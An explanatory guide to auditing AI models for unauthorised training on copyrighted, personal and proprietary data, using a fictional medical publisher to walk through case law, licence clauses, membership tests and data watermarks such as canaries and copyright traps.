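# Auditing AI models for unauthorised use of copyrighted, personal and proprietary data

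## What unauthorised use means and who can check for it

An AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a developer adjusts until the model predicts examples well. These examples, which may be text, images or records, are the training data. Developers gather too much of it for anyone to read and seldom disclose all of it. It may include novels, patient files or a company's paid database. Using such material is unauthorised when the developer lacked permission required by law, by a contract or by the rights of the people the data describes. The data owner (whoever holds rights in a dataset or controls access to it) often cannot tell whether this has happened. An audit is an attempt to find out for particular data and a particular model.

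A fictional publisher has a collection of 20,000 medical case reports, each a doctor's account of one patient's illness and treatment. It licenses them to hospitals and universities on terms that forbid AI training. Its editors notice that a new medical chatbot describes several rare cases in wording close to the reports', and suspect that the developer trained the underlying model on the collection. Whether they are right, and whether the publisher has a claim, depends on what happened to the files between the publisher's website and the chatbot's answer.

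### The stages of building a model

Developers acquire data by crawling the web, buying collections or downloading sets that others have compiled. The publisher's reports sit behind a login, so an ordinary crawler should not reach them, but someone with a subscriber's account could download them all or post copies on a file-sharing site. A hospital could also upload reports to an AI service whose terms let the vendor train on whatever customers send. Vendors often make this permission hard to find in their terms of service, according to *Legal Implications in AI Development and Deployment*, a guide from the law firm Sidley. Copying at this stage can infringe copyright, a subscriber who hands over the files breaks the licence, and anyone who bypasses the login may also be liable for doing so.

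The developer then stores the files, and a stored copy can infringe even if nobody trains on it. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a US judge accepted the training but not a library of pirated books. The location of the servers also matters. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the developer Stability AI in England for copying its pictures during training. Getty dropped the claim during the trial, after witnesses testified that all the work ran on cloud servers outside the UK, according to DLA Piper's *Can AI training result in copyright infringement?* (2026).

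Software then filters the text, discarding what looks like junk and removing duplicates so that the model does not train on the same page hundreds of times. A report that the developer downloaded may therefore never have reached the model, so proof of acquisition is strong evidence of copying but weaker evidence of training. Preparing the data can itself raise a copyright question. In a German case that a photographer brought against LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets, the Hamburg appeal court treated downloading and analysing his picture as reproduction, but held that an exception covered it.

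In initial training, the developer runs the surviving text through the model in batches, adjusting the weights after each one to improve the model's predictions. Fine-tuning repeats the process on a smaller, chosen dataset, for example to make a general model better at medicine. The publisher's 20,000 reports would be a tiny fraction of a web-scale collection but a substantial part of a medical fine-tuning set, where they would probably leave a clearer trace. One company may fine-tune a model that another built, so the publisher could easily accuse the wrong firm. DLA Piper expect liability to fall most often on whoever trained the model. Once training ends, the developer can delete every report, or lose its licence to them, and the chatbot will work as before.

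Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding, in which software searches the web or a database when a user asks a question, and the model writes its answer from the results. This doesn't change the model's weights, but Sidley lists its legal risks separately from those of training: breaching a website's terms, circumventing a paywall, and reproducing retrieved text word for word in the answer.

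Auditors can also easily mistake retrieval for training. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, sued Google, claiming that it had trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and reproduced them through the Gemini chatbot. Advising the EU's Court of Justice, Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption of training, but presumed that the chatbot had used the articles to answer questions (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). His opinion does not bind the court. Using articles to answer questions can breach press publishers' rights when the answer lets readers skip the article or when the software scrapes past a paywall, as *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) explains. The fictional publisher faces the same ambiguity, because if a university had left copies of the reports on an open web page, the chatbot could reproduce them without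 having been trained on them. The editors should therefore repeat their questions with web search switched off, or query the underlying model directly.

The last stage is the output, which can reproduce a passage of a report or reveal something about a patient. Courts have begun to disagree about whether a model that can output a text also contains a copy of it.

### Four kinds of protected data

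Copyright protects original wording and arrangement, but not facts. The publisher can own, or hold a licence to, the paragraphs describing a rash caused by a drug, but not the observation that the drug caused it. Little originality is required. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for a US federal appeals court, held that copyright protects the headnotes in the legal database Westlaw, which are short editorial summaries of points of law that editors try to keep within 800 characters.

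Personal data are information about an identifiable person. Case reports usually omit the patient's name, but an age, a town and a very rare diagnosis may be enough to identify the patient. The rights over these data belong to the patient, who has probably never heard of the developer and may not know that the report exists.

When data are under contract, the contract determines which uses are authorised. The publisher's ban on AI training binds the hospitals and universities that accepted it, but not a developer that signed nothing and obtained the files from a third party. US law partly addresses this gap by letting owners sue for interference with their contracts. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, brought such a claim against Ross as well as one for copyright infringement.

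A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Reports that hundreds of libraries can read are unlikely to qualify, but the publisher's unpublished coding of each case might. This coding could include a severity score and a note on how the patient was doing five years later.

A single medical report can contain a doctor's copyrighted prose, a patient's personal history and confidential coding, and also be covered by subscriber terms. Different people then have different claims over it, and each claim needs different proof. For copyright infringement, the publisher must show that someone copied protected expression. For breach of contract, it may be enough to show that a hospital passed the file on for training, even if the model learned only medical facts from it.

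### Whether the developer used the data, and whether the use was unlawful

These are separate questions, and a case can fail on either. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with several passages, and based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that the memo questions closely resembled. The trial judge compared the texts and concluded that no reasonable juror could deny that 2,243 of these headnotes had been copied. On appeal, Ross no longer disputed the copying, and the argument was about whether copyright covered the headnotes and whether the use was fair. The judge could compare the texts because the court had access to the memos.

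Like Company had no such evidence. Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court to declare the questions about training inadmissible, partly for lack of evidence that any training on the articles took place and partly because he does not consider training an "online use" of a press publication. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), describes the case as the Court's first on generative AI. If the judges follow his advice, a ruling on training will have to wait for a claimant with better proof.

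Courts differ on whether training is lawful. In the United States the issue is fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission, depending partly on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Two district court decisions of 2025, Bartz and Kadrey v. Meta, held that training a language model on books was fair use, though Sidley notes that the Kadrey plaintiffs brought too little evidence of market harm. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, defends the result as settled doctrine applied to a new technology. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross, which had used Westlaw's material for a very similar purpose and hoped to replace Westlaw. Ross's system only returned existing passages and generated no text, so the decision does not settle the matter for chatbots, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling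 May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning almost immediately. The combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan are the obvious place to do so. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, counts 56 outside briefs there, and the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), a plaintiff's account, reports that the judge has all the parties' arguments and must schedule a hearing. EU law instead has an exception that lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis), even commercially, unless the rightholder has opted out. In the LAION case the Hamburg court required opt-outs for online works to be machine-readable, and it applied the exception only to steps before training. Szpunar's provisional view is that training does involve reproduction,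 which makes the reach of the exception important. The UK's exception covers only non-commercial mining.

The fictional publisher might therefore prove that the developer used every one of its reports and still lose its copyright claim. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, so it would not by itself defeat the publisher's claim against a hospital that broke the licence.

### Loss, memorisation and false positive rate

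Without the developer's files, an auditor has to judge use from the model's behaviour. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts a text. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and for a passage it is usually the average over the tokens. Suppose a report contains the phrase "rash after eating figs", and treat each word as one token. A model trained on the report might give the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, for a loss of 0.38. The same model trained without the report might give 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.05, for a loss of 1.73. The auditor almost never has both models to compare. In a single model, a low loss could mean that the text was in the training data or merely that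 it was easy to predict, as "the patient made a full recovery" would be for any model trained on medical prose.

Memorisation is stronger evidence. A model has memorised a training item when it stores the item closely enough for someone to recover it, and getting the model to output the item is called extraction. Suppose the auditor supplies the first 50 tokens of a report and the model returns the next 50 exactly. A model that had never trained on the report, with an even chance of getting each token right, would return all 50 about once in a million billion attempts. The match is strong evidence only if the passage is distinctive. For a standard consent statement, where each token might have a 99 per cent chance, a model would return all 50 three times in five with no copy of that report in its training data. Failure to extract a report is weak evidence that the model didn't train on it,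 because a model trained on all 20,000 reports might output only a dozen.

The false positive rate is the share of unused data that a test wrongly flags as used. At a rate of 1 per cent, a test of all 20,000 reports would flag about 200 even if the developer had used none of them. A result of 210 hits would therefore be almost no evidence of use, but 3,000 would be far more than false positives at that rate would explain. The auditor has to estimate the rate from comparable texts that were certainly absent from training, and those can be hard to find.

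### Who audits, and with what access

The parties who can check for unauthorised use have different levels of access, and greater access removes some doubts. The data owner usually checks first, from outside, by sending the model queries and reading the answers, sometimes with token probabilities. An expert appointed by a court or hired by a party may get access to the weights, the training data or the developer's records of how it built the model, within limits that the judge sets. A regulator may have powers to demand documents without a lawsuit. The developer can examine everything it has kept.

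| What the auditor can examine | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Whether the system repeats distinctive passages or details | Whether they came from training, live retrieval or a quotation elsewhere |
| Answers with token probabilities | The loss on each report, and patterns across the collection | Whether a low loss reflects training or predictable text |
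| Weights | Exact losses and large-scale attempts at extraction, free of web search, output filters and query limits | How the reports reached the developer; and absence of a trace is still not absence of use |
| Training data | Whether the reports are there, by direct search | Whether the set is complete, and whether the developer trained this model on it |
| Build records, such as download logs, filtering code, training configurations and internal messages | Which files went into which training run, when and from what source | Whatever the developer did not record or did not keep |

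Some developers publish their models' weights, which gives any outsider that level of access without a court order. Fewer publish the training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, meaning models with many uses, to publish a summary of their training content. According to DLA Piper, this summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, for example by listing the main collections. If the summary listed "medical literature", the publisher would know where to look but not whether its own reports were included.

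A developer's own audit can be the most complete, but it is also the hardest for anyone else to trust. If the developer searches the final training set and finds no case reports, that is a good answer to the publisher's complaint, provided the developer searched the right version, included the fine-tuning data, and looked for reformatted and partial copies as well as exact ones. The publisher can't check any of these conditions from outside.

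## Setting licence terms and access controls before sharing data

The publisher can set terms for the hospitals and universities that subscribe to its reports, but not for a developer it has never dealt with. If the reports leaked, it was probably through a subscriber, and the licence can require every subscriber to keep records and let an inspector examine them. Such records increasingly matter in court. Leshchenko (2026) observes in *What Recent Dataset Suits Signal For AI Training Litigation* that plaintiffs now concentrate on where a training dataset came from and what records prove its chain of custody.

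### The clauses of a data licence

A licence should list what subscribers may do, because a list of prohibitions will miss uses that nobody foresaw. UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022), under which researchers receive health data on 500,000 British volunteers, limits them to an approved project and to the rights it expressly grants. The fictional publisher could let subscribers' staff and students read, search and quote the reports for patient care, teaching and their own research. "Research" needs a limit, since a university laboratory could fine-tune a medical model on the reports and accurately call it research.

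The ban on training is the clause most likely to fail through loose wording. Suppose the present licence reads "Subscribers may not use the reports to train AI." A hospital uploads 3,000 reports to an online summarising service, and the service's provider fine-tunes its model on them, as its terms allow. The hospital can answer that it wanted summaries and trained nothing, and the provider never signed the licence. A university lecturer turns another 2,000 reports into exam questions and gives them to a company, which trains on the questions. The lecturer can argue that the questions are not "the reports". (Ross's contractor built its training memos from Westlaw's headnotes in much the same way.) "AI" is vague too: it might cover the hospital's own statistical model for predicting readmissions, or only chatbots. A tighter ban would read:

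> The Subscriber shall not use the Reports or Derived Material to train, fine-tune, evaluate or otherwise develop a machine-learning model, and shall not enable anyone else to do so, including by submitting them to a service whose terms allow its provider to do so. "Derived Material" means any summary, translation, question set, dataset or model parameters that anyone produces from the Reports. The Subscriber may use software that searches the Reports and drafts answers for its own staff, if no provider keeps the Reports or uses them to adjust a model.

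The last sentence permits retrieval, which hospitals will want.

Parts of this ban may be unenforceable against universities. UK law overrides contract terms that stop people with lawful access from copying works for non-commercial text and data mining, and the EU's 2019 copyright directive does the same for scientific mining by research organisations. The law is unsettled on how far either exception covers training a generative model. Neither exception allows a university to hand the reports to a commercial developer, so the limits on passing data on may protect the publisher more than the ban does.

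UK Biobank's researchers may not share, sell or give the data to anyone outside the agreement. If they do, UK Biobank can end the agreement at once and demand that they return or destroy the data. Subcontractors are harder to exclude, because hospitals depend on outside firms for storage and software. UK Biobank requires researchers to bind each subcontractor to equivalent restrictions and to keep the right to dismiss it immediately for breaking them. The publisher should copy this, and should also make each subscriber answer for its own people, so that a hospital can't blame a trainee who borrowed a colleague's password. Genomics England's *Research Network Access Agreement (Academic)* (2024), which governs access to a national collection of patients' genomes, makes an institution liable for the acts of everyone it approves as if they were its own.

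To trace a leak, an auditor needs to know who downloaded which reports, when, and which outside services received them. The publisher can log downloads itself, and its logs are better evidence than subscribers' records because subscribers can't edit them. It relies on subscribers to record what happens after a download, so the licence should require them to keep a register of copies and of every outside service to which staff submit reports. The licence should also require them to report suspected leaks quickly; UK Biobank allows 24 hours and includes near misses. UK Biobank also requires an annual report on the research and suspends access when a report is overdue, which it can do without going to court.

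The audit clause lets someone check the register:

> An independent auditor appointed by the Publisher may inspect the Subscriber's register, access logs and service provider contracts once a year on 30 days' notice, and at any time on reasonable suspicion of a breach. The Publisher shall pay for the audit unless the auditor finds a material breach, in which case the Subscriber shall pay. The auditor shall keep patient and commercial information secret, and shall tell the Publisher only whether a breach occurred and the evidence for it.

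Few hospitals would let a publisher's staff look through systems that hold patient records, so the draft provides for an outside auditor and a restricted report. Without the provision for audits on suspicion, a subscriber that passed an audit in January could leak the collection in February and face no inspection for eleven months. The publisher cannot afford to audit hundreds of subscribers, so it would pick those with odd download logs, such as an account that fetched 6,000 reports in one night. The clause covers only the subscriber. The publisher could inspect the summarising service only if the hospital's contract with the provider had a similar clause, and a large provider may well refuse one.

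When the licence ends, the subscriber should destroy every copy, including backups and Derived Material, and a named officer should sign a certificate that lists the systems searched. The certificate is only the subscriber's word, but if a copy turns up, the publisher can easily prove that a false certificate breached the licence. A duty to delete achieves little if nobody enforces it. In April 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked for even a rough estimate of how many researchers had not complied with the duty to delete UK Biobank data (Parallel Parliament, *UK Biobank Data*, 2026). In June, UK Biobank's oversight committee counted about 1,500 institutions that had been free to download data before August 2024, and about 700 that had failed to confirm deletion (UK Biobank, 2026). UK Biobank's contract allows it to audit deletion, and the committee recommended that it do so.

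Those 700 contracts have expired, but the duty to delete survives termination. The publisher needs the training ban, the register and the audit right to survive as well, because a model trained on the reports in the last month of a subscription might reach the public a year later. A six-year survival period would match the ordinary time limit for contract claims in England, and subscribers would have to keep their registers for that long.

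### Trade secrets as the owner's claim

Trade-secret law can apply to a developer that signed no licence and obtained the data from someone else. Of the publisher's material, only the unpublished severity scores and follow-up notes might be secret enough. They would also need commercial value, which the publisher could show if competitors would pay for them, and reasonable protection. For example, the publisher could limit access to a few staff with individual accounts and confidentiality agreements. If it had emailed the scores to a dozen hospitals without conditions, it would probably have lost the claim. Genomics England's agreement defines its research dataset as confidential information, so no recipient can later claim not to have known this. Developers use the same law to protect their own datasets. When the AI company xAI challenged a California disclosure law, the court accepted that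 datasets "could be trade secrets" but found xAI's pleading too abstract, according to Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*.

The owner must also plead misappropriation, meaning that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret when it knew, or should have known, that someone had obtained it improperly. Another xAI case shows how much a US court can demand before it lets a plaintiff see the defendant's files. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI's engineers to obtain confidential information, including source code. The case concerned what former employees knew or took with them, not a scraped dataset.

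Judge Rita Lin first dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had identified eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but no misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026), she reasoned that even if the employees had stolen something significant, xAI had sued the wrong party. xAI then asked for a six-month pause to investigate, which Lin refused because a plaintiff should investigate before it sues (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

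On 15 June the judge dismissed xAI's amended complaint against OpenAI for good. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer, to reveal anything about the Grok chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. The litigator Sarah Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* that the federal statute required xAI to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets.

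The publisher would probably fail in the same way if it could show only that one of its data managers had copied the severity scores and then joined the developer. It would need facts implicating the developer itself, such as a chatbot that returned unpublished scores for particular cases, or a hospital's record of sending the file to the developer. An audit clause can produce records like the hospital's before any lawsuit begins. A claim over scraped data might be easier to plead in one respect, because if the developer's own crawler had got past the login, the misconduct would be the developer's and not a former employee's.

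### Controlled health and genomic data

Medical research bodies already write AI training into their access terms. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) releases human genomic data to approved researchers, who agree not to pass them on. Under NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), a generative model developed from the data counts as a derivative of them, including its parameters. Researchers may train one if NIH has approved the use, but they may share it only with collaborators who also have approval, and must not keep it after the project closes. Pasting the data into a public chatbot also breaks the agreement. NIH says it set these rules because models may memorise and leak their training data, and it describes the restriction on sharing as temporary. In December, NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy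 for controlled-access data. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed the proposal as under consideration in late November 2026.

UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* lets researchers keep the design of a model they train on participants' records, but requires them to return the parameters to UK Biobank. They may also offer the trained model to third parties, unless it could reproduce the records, generate equivalent ones or otherwise substitute for them. The researcher who wants to share the model decides whether it could. The oversight committee is more cautious and sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt trained weights to reproduce the underlying data.

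In a secure research environment, researchers log in to the data holder's computers to analyse the data and take out only results that the holder has checked, so the holder does not hand over the data files. At Genomics England, researchers cannot analyse any data until a committee has approved their proposal. UK LLC (2026), which hosts data from long-running British health studies, does not allow researchers to bring AI models in or take them out.

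In 2026 UK Biobank discovered a breach that exploited a gap in such a system. Two years earlier it had moved nearly all new projects on to its own platform and blocked downloads of the original files. Researchers could still export their results, with no check that the files contained no participants' records. On 14 April an anonymous email warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff went through more than 160 listings and found three that appeared to offer participants' records, without names or addresses. UK Biobank believes that the people responsible altered the data and then exported them. In two cases the hospital said someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. Alibaba removed the listings, apparently before anyone bought the data. In *A message to our participants*,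 Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, called the incident "a clear breach of the contract". The committee reports no AI training on the files, so the case tests the access terms but provides no evidence about models.

UK Biobank's monitoring had missed the listings, but its tracing worked better. Analysts matched identifiers in one seller's screenshot to a project at a Beijing hospital. However, the dataset behind that listing matched a project at a different hospital, in Shanghai, and the committee could not explain the discrepancy. It also conceded that it relied heavily on what the institutions told it and had little chance to verify this. The campaign group medConfidential, in *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, calls the review "neither comprehensive nor forensic". The publisher could also make leaks traceable by giving each subscriber a slightly different copy of the reports,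 a simple form of hidden marker.

UK Biobank closed the platform until it could check exports. It estimates that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff, and plans an automated system for early 2027. Most British secure environments still rely on manual checks, according to HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*. Under its July guidance, the government now expects major holders of genomic data to use secure environments and control international access, as described in the Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). Trained models will strain these checks further, because a person can recognise patients' records by reading a table but not by reading a file of weights.

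### Machine-readable opt-outs

Owners of material on the open web usually have no signed contract with those who copy it, so they rely on signals. The most common is robots.txt, a text file that names crawlers and lists the pages they should not fetch. Owners can also reserve their rights in a page's metadata. After the Hamburg court's ruling in the LAION case, a publisher that wants to opt out of the EU's text and data mining exception should not rely on a sentence in its terms of use.

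An opt-out does not block crawlers, which can ignore robots.txt or never look for it. The file applies only to the website that hosts it, so a publisher's robots.txt does not cover copies of its reports that a university posts on an open page. It also does not undo copying that took place before the publisher added it, so the publisher should keep dated versions to prove which crawlers it excluded on a given day. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, but having a policy does not show that a developer followed it.

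Server logs are better evidence because they record which crawlers requested which pages. However, they identify a crawler mainly by the name it supplies, which its operator can falsify. If the network address confirms that the developer's crawler fetched a forbidden page, the publisher can show that the developer disregarded the opt-out when it collected data. The developer may still have filtered the page out before training. If the log shows no such visit, the developer may have got the same report from another site.

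## Adding hidden markers to data before release

Server logs can show that a crawler copied data, but not that a developer trained a model on it. To help detect training, a data owner can add a marker to the data before release and later test the suspect model for traces of it. The marker may be a random string, an invented fact or a slight bias in word choice. The owner should choose it at random, with known probabilities, so that they can calculate the chance of a false accusation.

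### The rank test

Suppose the fictional publisher adds a random nine-digit reference number to one report, and a year later finds that a chatbot's underlying model has a low loss on that number. A low loss on unmarked text would prove little, because the publisher has no version of the model trained without that text. The random number allows an easier comparison, between the model's loss on that number and its loss on numbers the publisher could have drawn but did not.

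Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, turn this comparison into a formal test. The owner picks a canary x uniformly at random from a set X of candidates and adds it to the data. Once the model is released, the owner computes the model's loss on every candidate and concludes that the developer used the data if x has one of the k lowest losses. The false positive rate is then at most k/|X|, where |X| is the number of candidates.

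For any given model that does not depend on the draw, the losses on the members of X are fixed, so their order is fixed too, and at most k members can occupy the first k places. Since the owner drew x uniformly, the chance that x is one of them is at most k/|X|. This bound holds for every such model, so it also holds on average over all the models the developer might have trained. The proof requires no assumptions about the model's design or the rest of its training data, so an outsider who knows neither can use it.

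The test assumes that the model is independent of the random draw that chose the marker, which can be false even if the developer left the marked file out. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and none of the novels would still have a lower loss on the text with "Harry Potter" in it, because many Wikipedia pages use the name that was drawn. A canary should therefore be something that nobody will quote or discuss, such as a random string in a part of a web page that browsers do not display.

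There are a billion nine-digit numbers, too many to check, so the publisher samples a million alternatives at random and finds that the model's loss is lowest on the publisher's own number. If the model did not depend on which number the publisher drew, that number was equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000,001, so its chance of ranking first was about one in a million. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the developer did not use the data.

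A single canary often leaves too faint a trace to be persuasive alone, but many canaries together can give strong evidence. Suppose the publisher independently draws a canary for each of 200 reports, and 12 of them rank in the top 1 per cent of the candidates they were drawn from. If the data were not used, each canary would have a 1 per cent chance of ranking that high, and the publisher should expect about two to do so. The chance of 12 or more is the sum of C(200, j) × 0.01^j × 0.99^(200−j) for j from 12 to 200, which is about one in a million. This calculation requires a separate draw for each report. If all 200 reports carried the same string, there would be only one draw.

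The developer will ask whether the publisher picked its numbers after seeing which ones scored well. The publisher can answer by depositing the candidates, the draw and the planned threshold with a notary before release. It should also count every test it runs, because testing 50 innocent models at a false positive rate of 1 per cent gives it about a 40 per cent chance of wrongly accusing at least one developer.

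### Canaries and copyright traps

Mapmakers and dictionary editors used to include invented streets and words to catch copyists. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested a similar technique on a language model in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. They put a unique passage of 25, 50 or 100 tokens into each of 7,500 public-domain books, repeating it up to 1,000 times within the book. A partner team then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on 3 trillion tokens that included the books. The researchers generated more passages in the same way, left them out of training, and measured how well several tests could distinguish them from the passages in the books.

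Detection was measured by AUC, the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen used item above a randomly chosen unused one; guessing gives 0.5. On books without traps, two of the best existing tests scored 0.51 and 0.52. Traps of 50 tokens repeated 100 times did no better, at 0.52. Traps of 100 tokens reached 0.64 with 100 repetitions and 0.75 with 1,000. With 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times, the AUC was about 0.8 for passages that were hard for another language model to predict, compared with 0.65 for predictable ones.

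An AUC of 0.75 is weak evidence about a single book, but the rank test can combine results from many traps. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 8 per cent of traps with that AUC would land in the top 1 per cent, or 17 out of 200. At an AUC of 0.52, only two or three would, about as many as expected by chance. However, 200 traps of 100 tokens, each repeated 1,000 times, would add 20 million tokens and double the size of the publisher's collection if its reports average 1,000 tokens each.

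Larger models probably need fewer repetitions of a marker. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on hashes, which are random-looking strings that software computes from files. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times in its training data. They also found that a marker weakens as the training set grows but stays strong if the model grows too.

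Few readers would tolerate a passage that recurs hundreds of times, so the owner has to hide it. Meeus and colleagues placed a trap in an invisible element of a web page and confirmed that a standard crawler collected it. This method would suit a publisher worried about crawlers, but it would not catch a subscriber who copied the visible text or passed on a PDF, which is the more likely way for the fictional publisher's reports to leak.

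### Invented facts

Documents can repeat a made-up fact without repeating any sentence. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many different documents about the Heritage Pie, a fictional dessert from Argentina that contains pheasant, okra and papaya. They drew such details from lists of plausible alternatives so they could compare a model's loss on the chosen combination with its loss on 1,000 others (with France and turkey instead of Argentina and pheasant, for example), much as in the rank test.

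They trained small models, with 160 million parameters, on 100 million tokens of ordinary text plus the pie documents. With at least 256 pie documents, less than 0.1 per cent of the data, the result was significant at the 5 per cent level for every document length they tried. The trace weakened when they enlarged the training set to a billion tokens. They also took a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens and trained it further on 100 million tokens mixed with 1,000 pie documents. The trace was clear, and nearly as strong after they fine-tuned the model to answer questions.

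The fine-tuned model then gave the right details 76.5 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it about the pie. The method's main advantage is that it needs only the model's text answers. Many commercial chatbots return text without token probabilities, so an outsider cannot compute a loss. The data owner can still calculate the exact probability of a chance match. If an owner draws four details independently from lists of 50, there are 6.25 million combinations, and a model that does not depend on the draw has one chance in 6.25 million of giving all four.

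Invented facts lower the quality of the data. Cui and colleagues argue that the owner can hide the documents from ordinary visitors, so that the invented facts affect only unauthorised scrapers. The publisher cannot rely on this, because its licence lets hospitals run search software over the reports. That software might also read the hidden text and show a doctor a drug reaction that never happened, so any fact the publisher invents must have no bearing on treatment.

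### Watermarks in the choice of words

A data watermark spreads the marker thinly through ordinary prose. The most common scheme, which engineers first used to identify text written by AI, has four steps:

1. The owner draws a secret key at random.
2. At each position in a text, a program combines the key with the preceding few tokens, typically two, to select part of the vocabulary, say a quarter. These are the favoured words at that position. After "the patient" they might include "reported" and "described" but not "said".
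3. A language model rewrites each document with the probabilities of the favoured words raised a little. The result reads normally but contains more favoured words than chance would put there.
4. To test a suspect model, the owner counts how often the model's own word choices are favoured ones.

If the model never trained on text marked with this key, each word choice has a 25 per cent chance of being a favoured word. In 10,000 choices the owner should expect 2,500 favoured words, with a standard deviation of 43. The probability of 2,700 or more would be about two in a million. That bias of two percentage points is detectable because the number of choices is large.

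Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that a watermark's bias passes from the text to a model trained on it. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 question-and-answer pairs, varying the share that came from a watermarked model. If they had the marked texts, they could detect the training when that share was 1 per cent. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰ from the model's answers alone, and below 10⁻³⁰ when they could run the model themselves and read its prediction for each next token of the marked texts. Without those texts, the share had to be about 5 per cent with full access to the model, and about 10 per cent through a chat interface. A second round of fine-tuning on text written by people raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence.

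The count is meaningful only if the owner scores each combination of words once. Sander and colleagues tested models that had never trained on watermarked data. Without strict removal of repeats, the average p-value through a chat interface was below 10⁻³⁰, which would wrongly be taken as extremely strong evidence of training on that data. This happens because a model tends to copy phrases from the marked prompt, and a naive count treats each copy as new evidence. With the repeats removed, the p-values were as expected. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking (2025)* applies the same method to the test questions used to grade models, and notes that the bias is easier to detect the more closely a model fits the marked text.

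These successes came mostly from fine-tuning, where marked text is a sizeable share of the data. The publisher's 20-million-token collection would be 5 per cent of a 400-million-token fine-tuning set, but less than 0.001 per cent of a 3-trillion-token training run. Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, tested heavier dilution by mixing watermarked documents into training runs of 10 billion tokens. They found no clear signal after a single pass over about half a million marked tokens. After 16 passes, the signal was unmistakable in models trained from scratch and weaker in one that had already trained on other data.

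Some keys give high scores even on models that were not trained on text marked with them, because the words a key favours happen to suit the model and the documents. Kirchenbauer and colleagues deal with most of this by using the rank test to compare the owner's key with a million random keys. The test limits the false alarm rate across random choices of key, but an owner who has drawn an unlucky key and tests it on 20 similar models may get 20 false alarms. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest screening out such keys in advance, but the owner must then screen the comparison keys in the same way for the ranking to stay fair.

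### Comparing published and unpublished wordings

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also trained matching models on the original, unmarked documents. Tests based on loss detected this use almost perfectly, even after one pass, but setting a threshold required either comparison texts known to be absent from training or a set of similar models. An owner can create the comparison texts in advance. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, had a language model reword each document several times, watermarking each version with a different key. They published one version, chosen at random, and kept the others private. If a model's loss is consistently lower on the published versions, the model probably trained on them.

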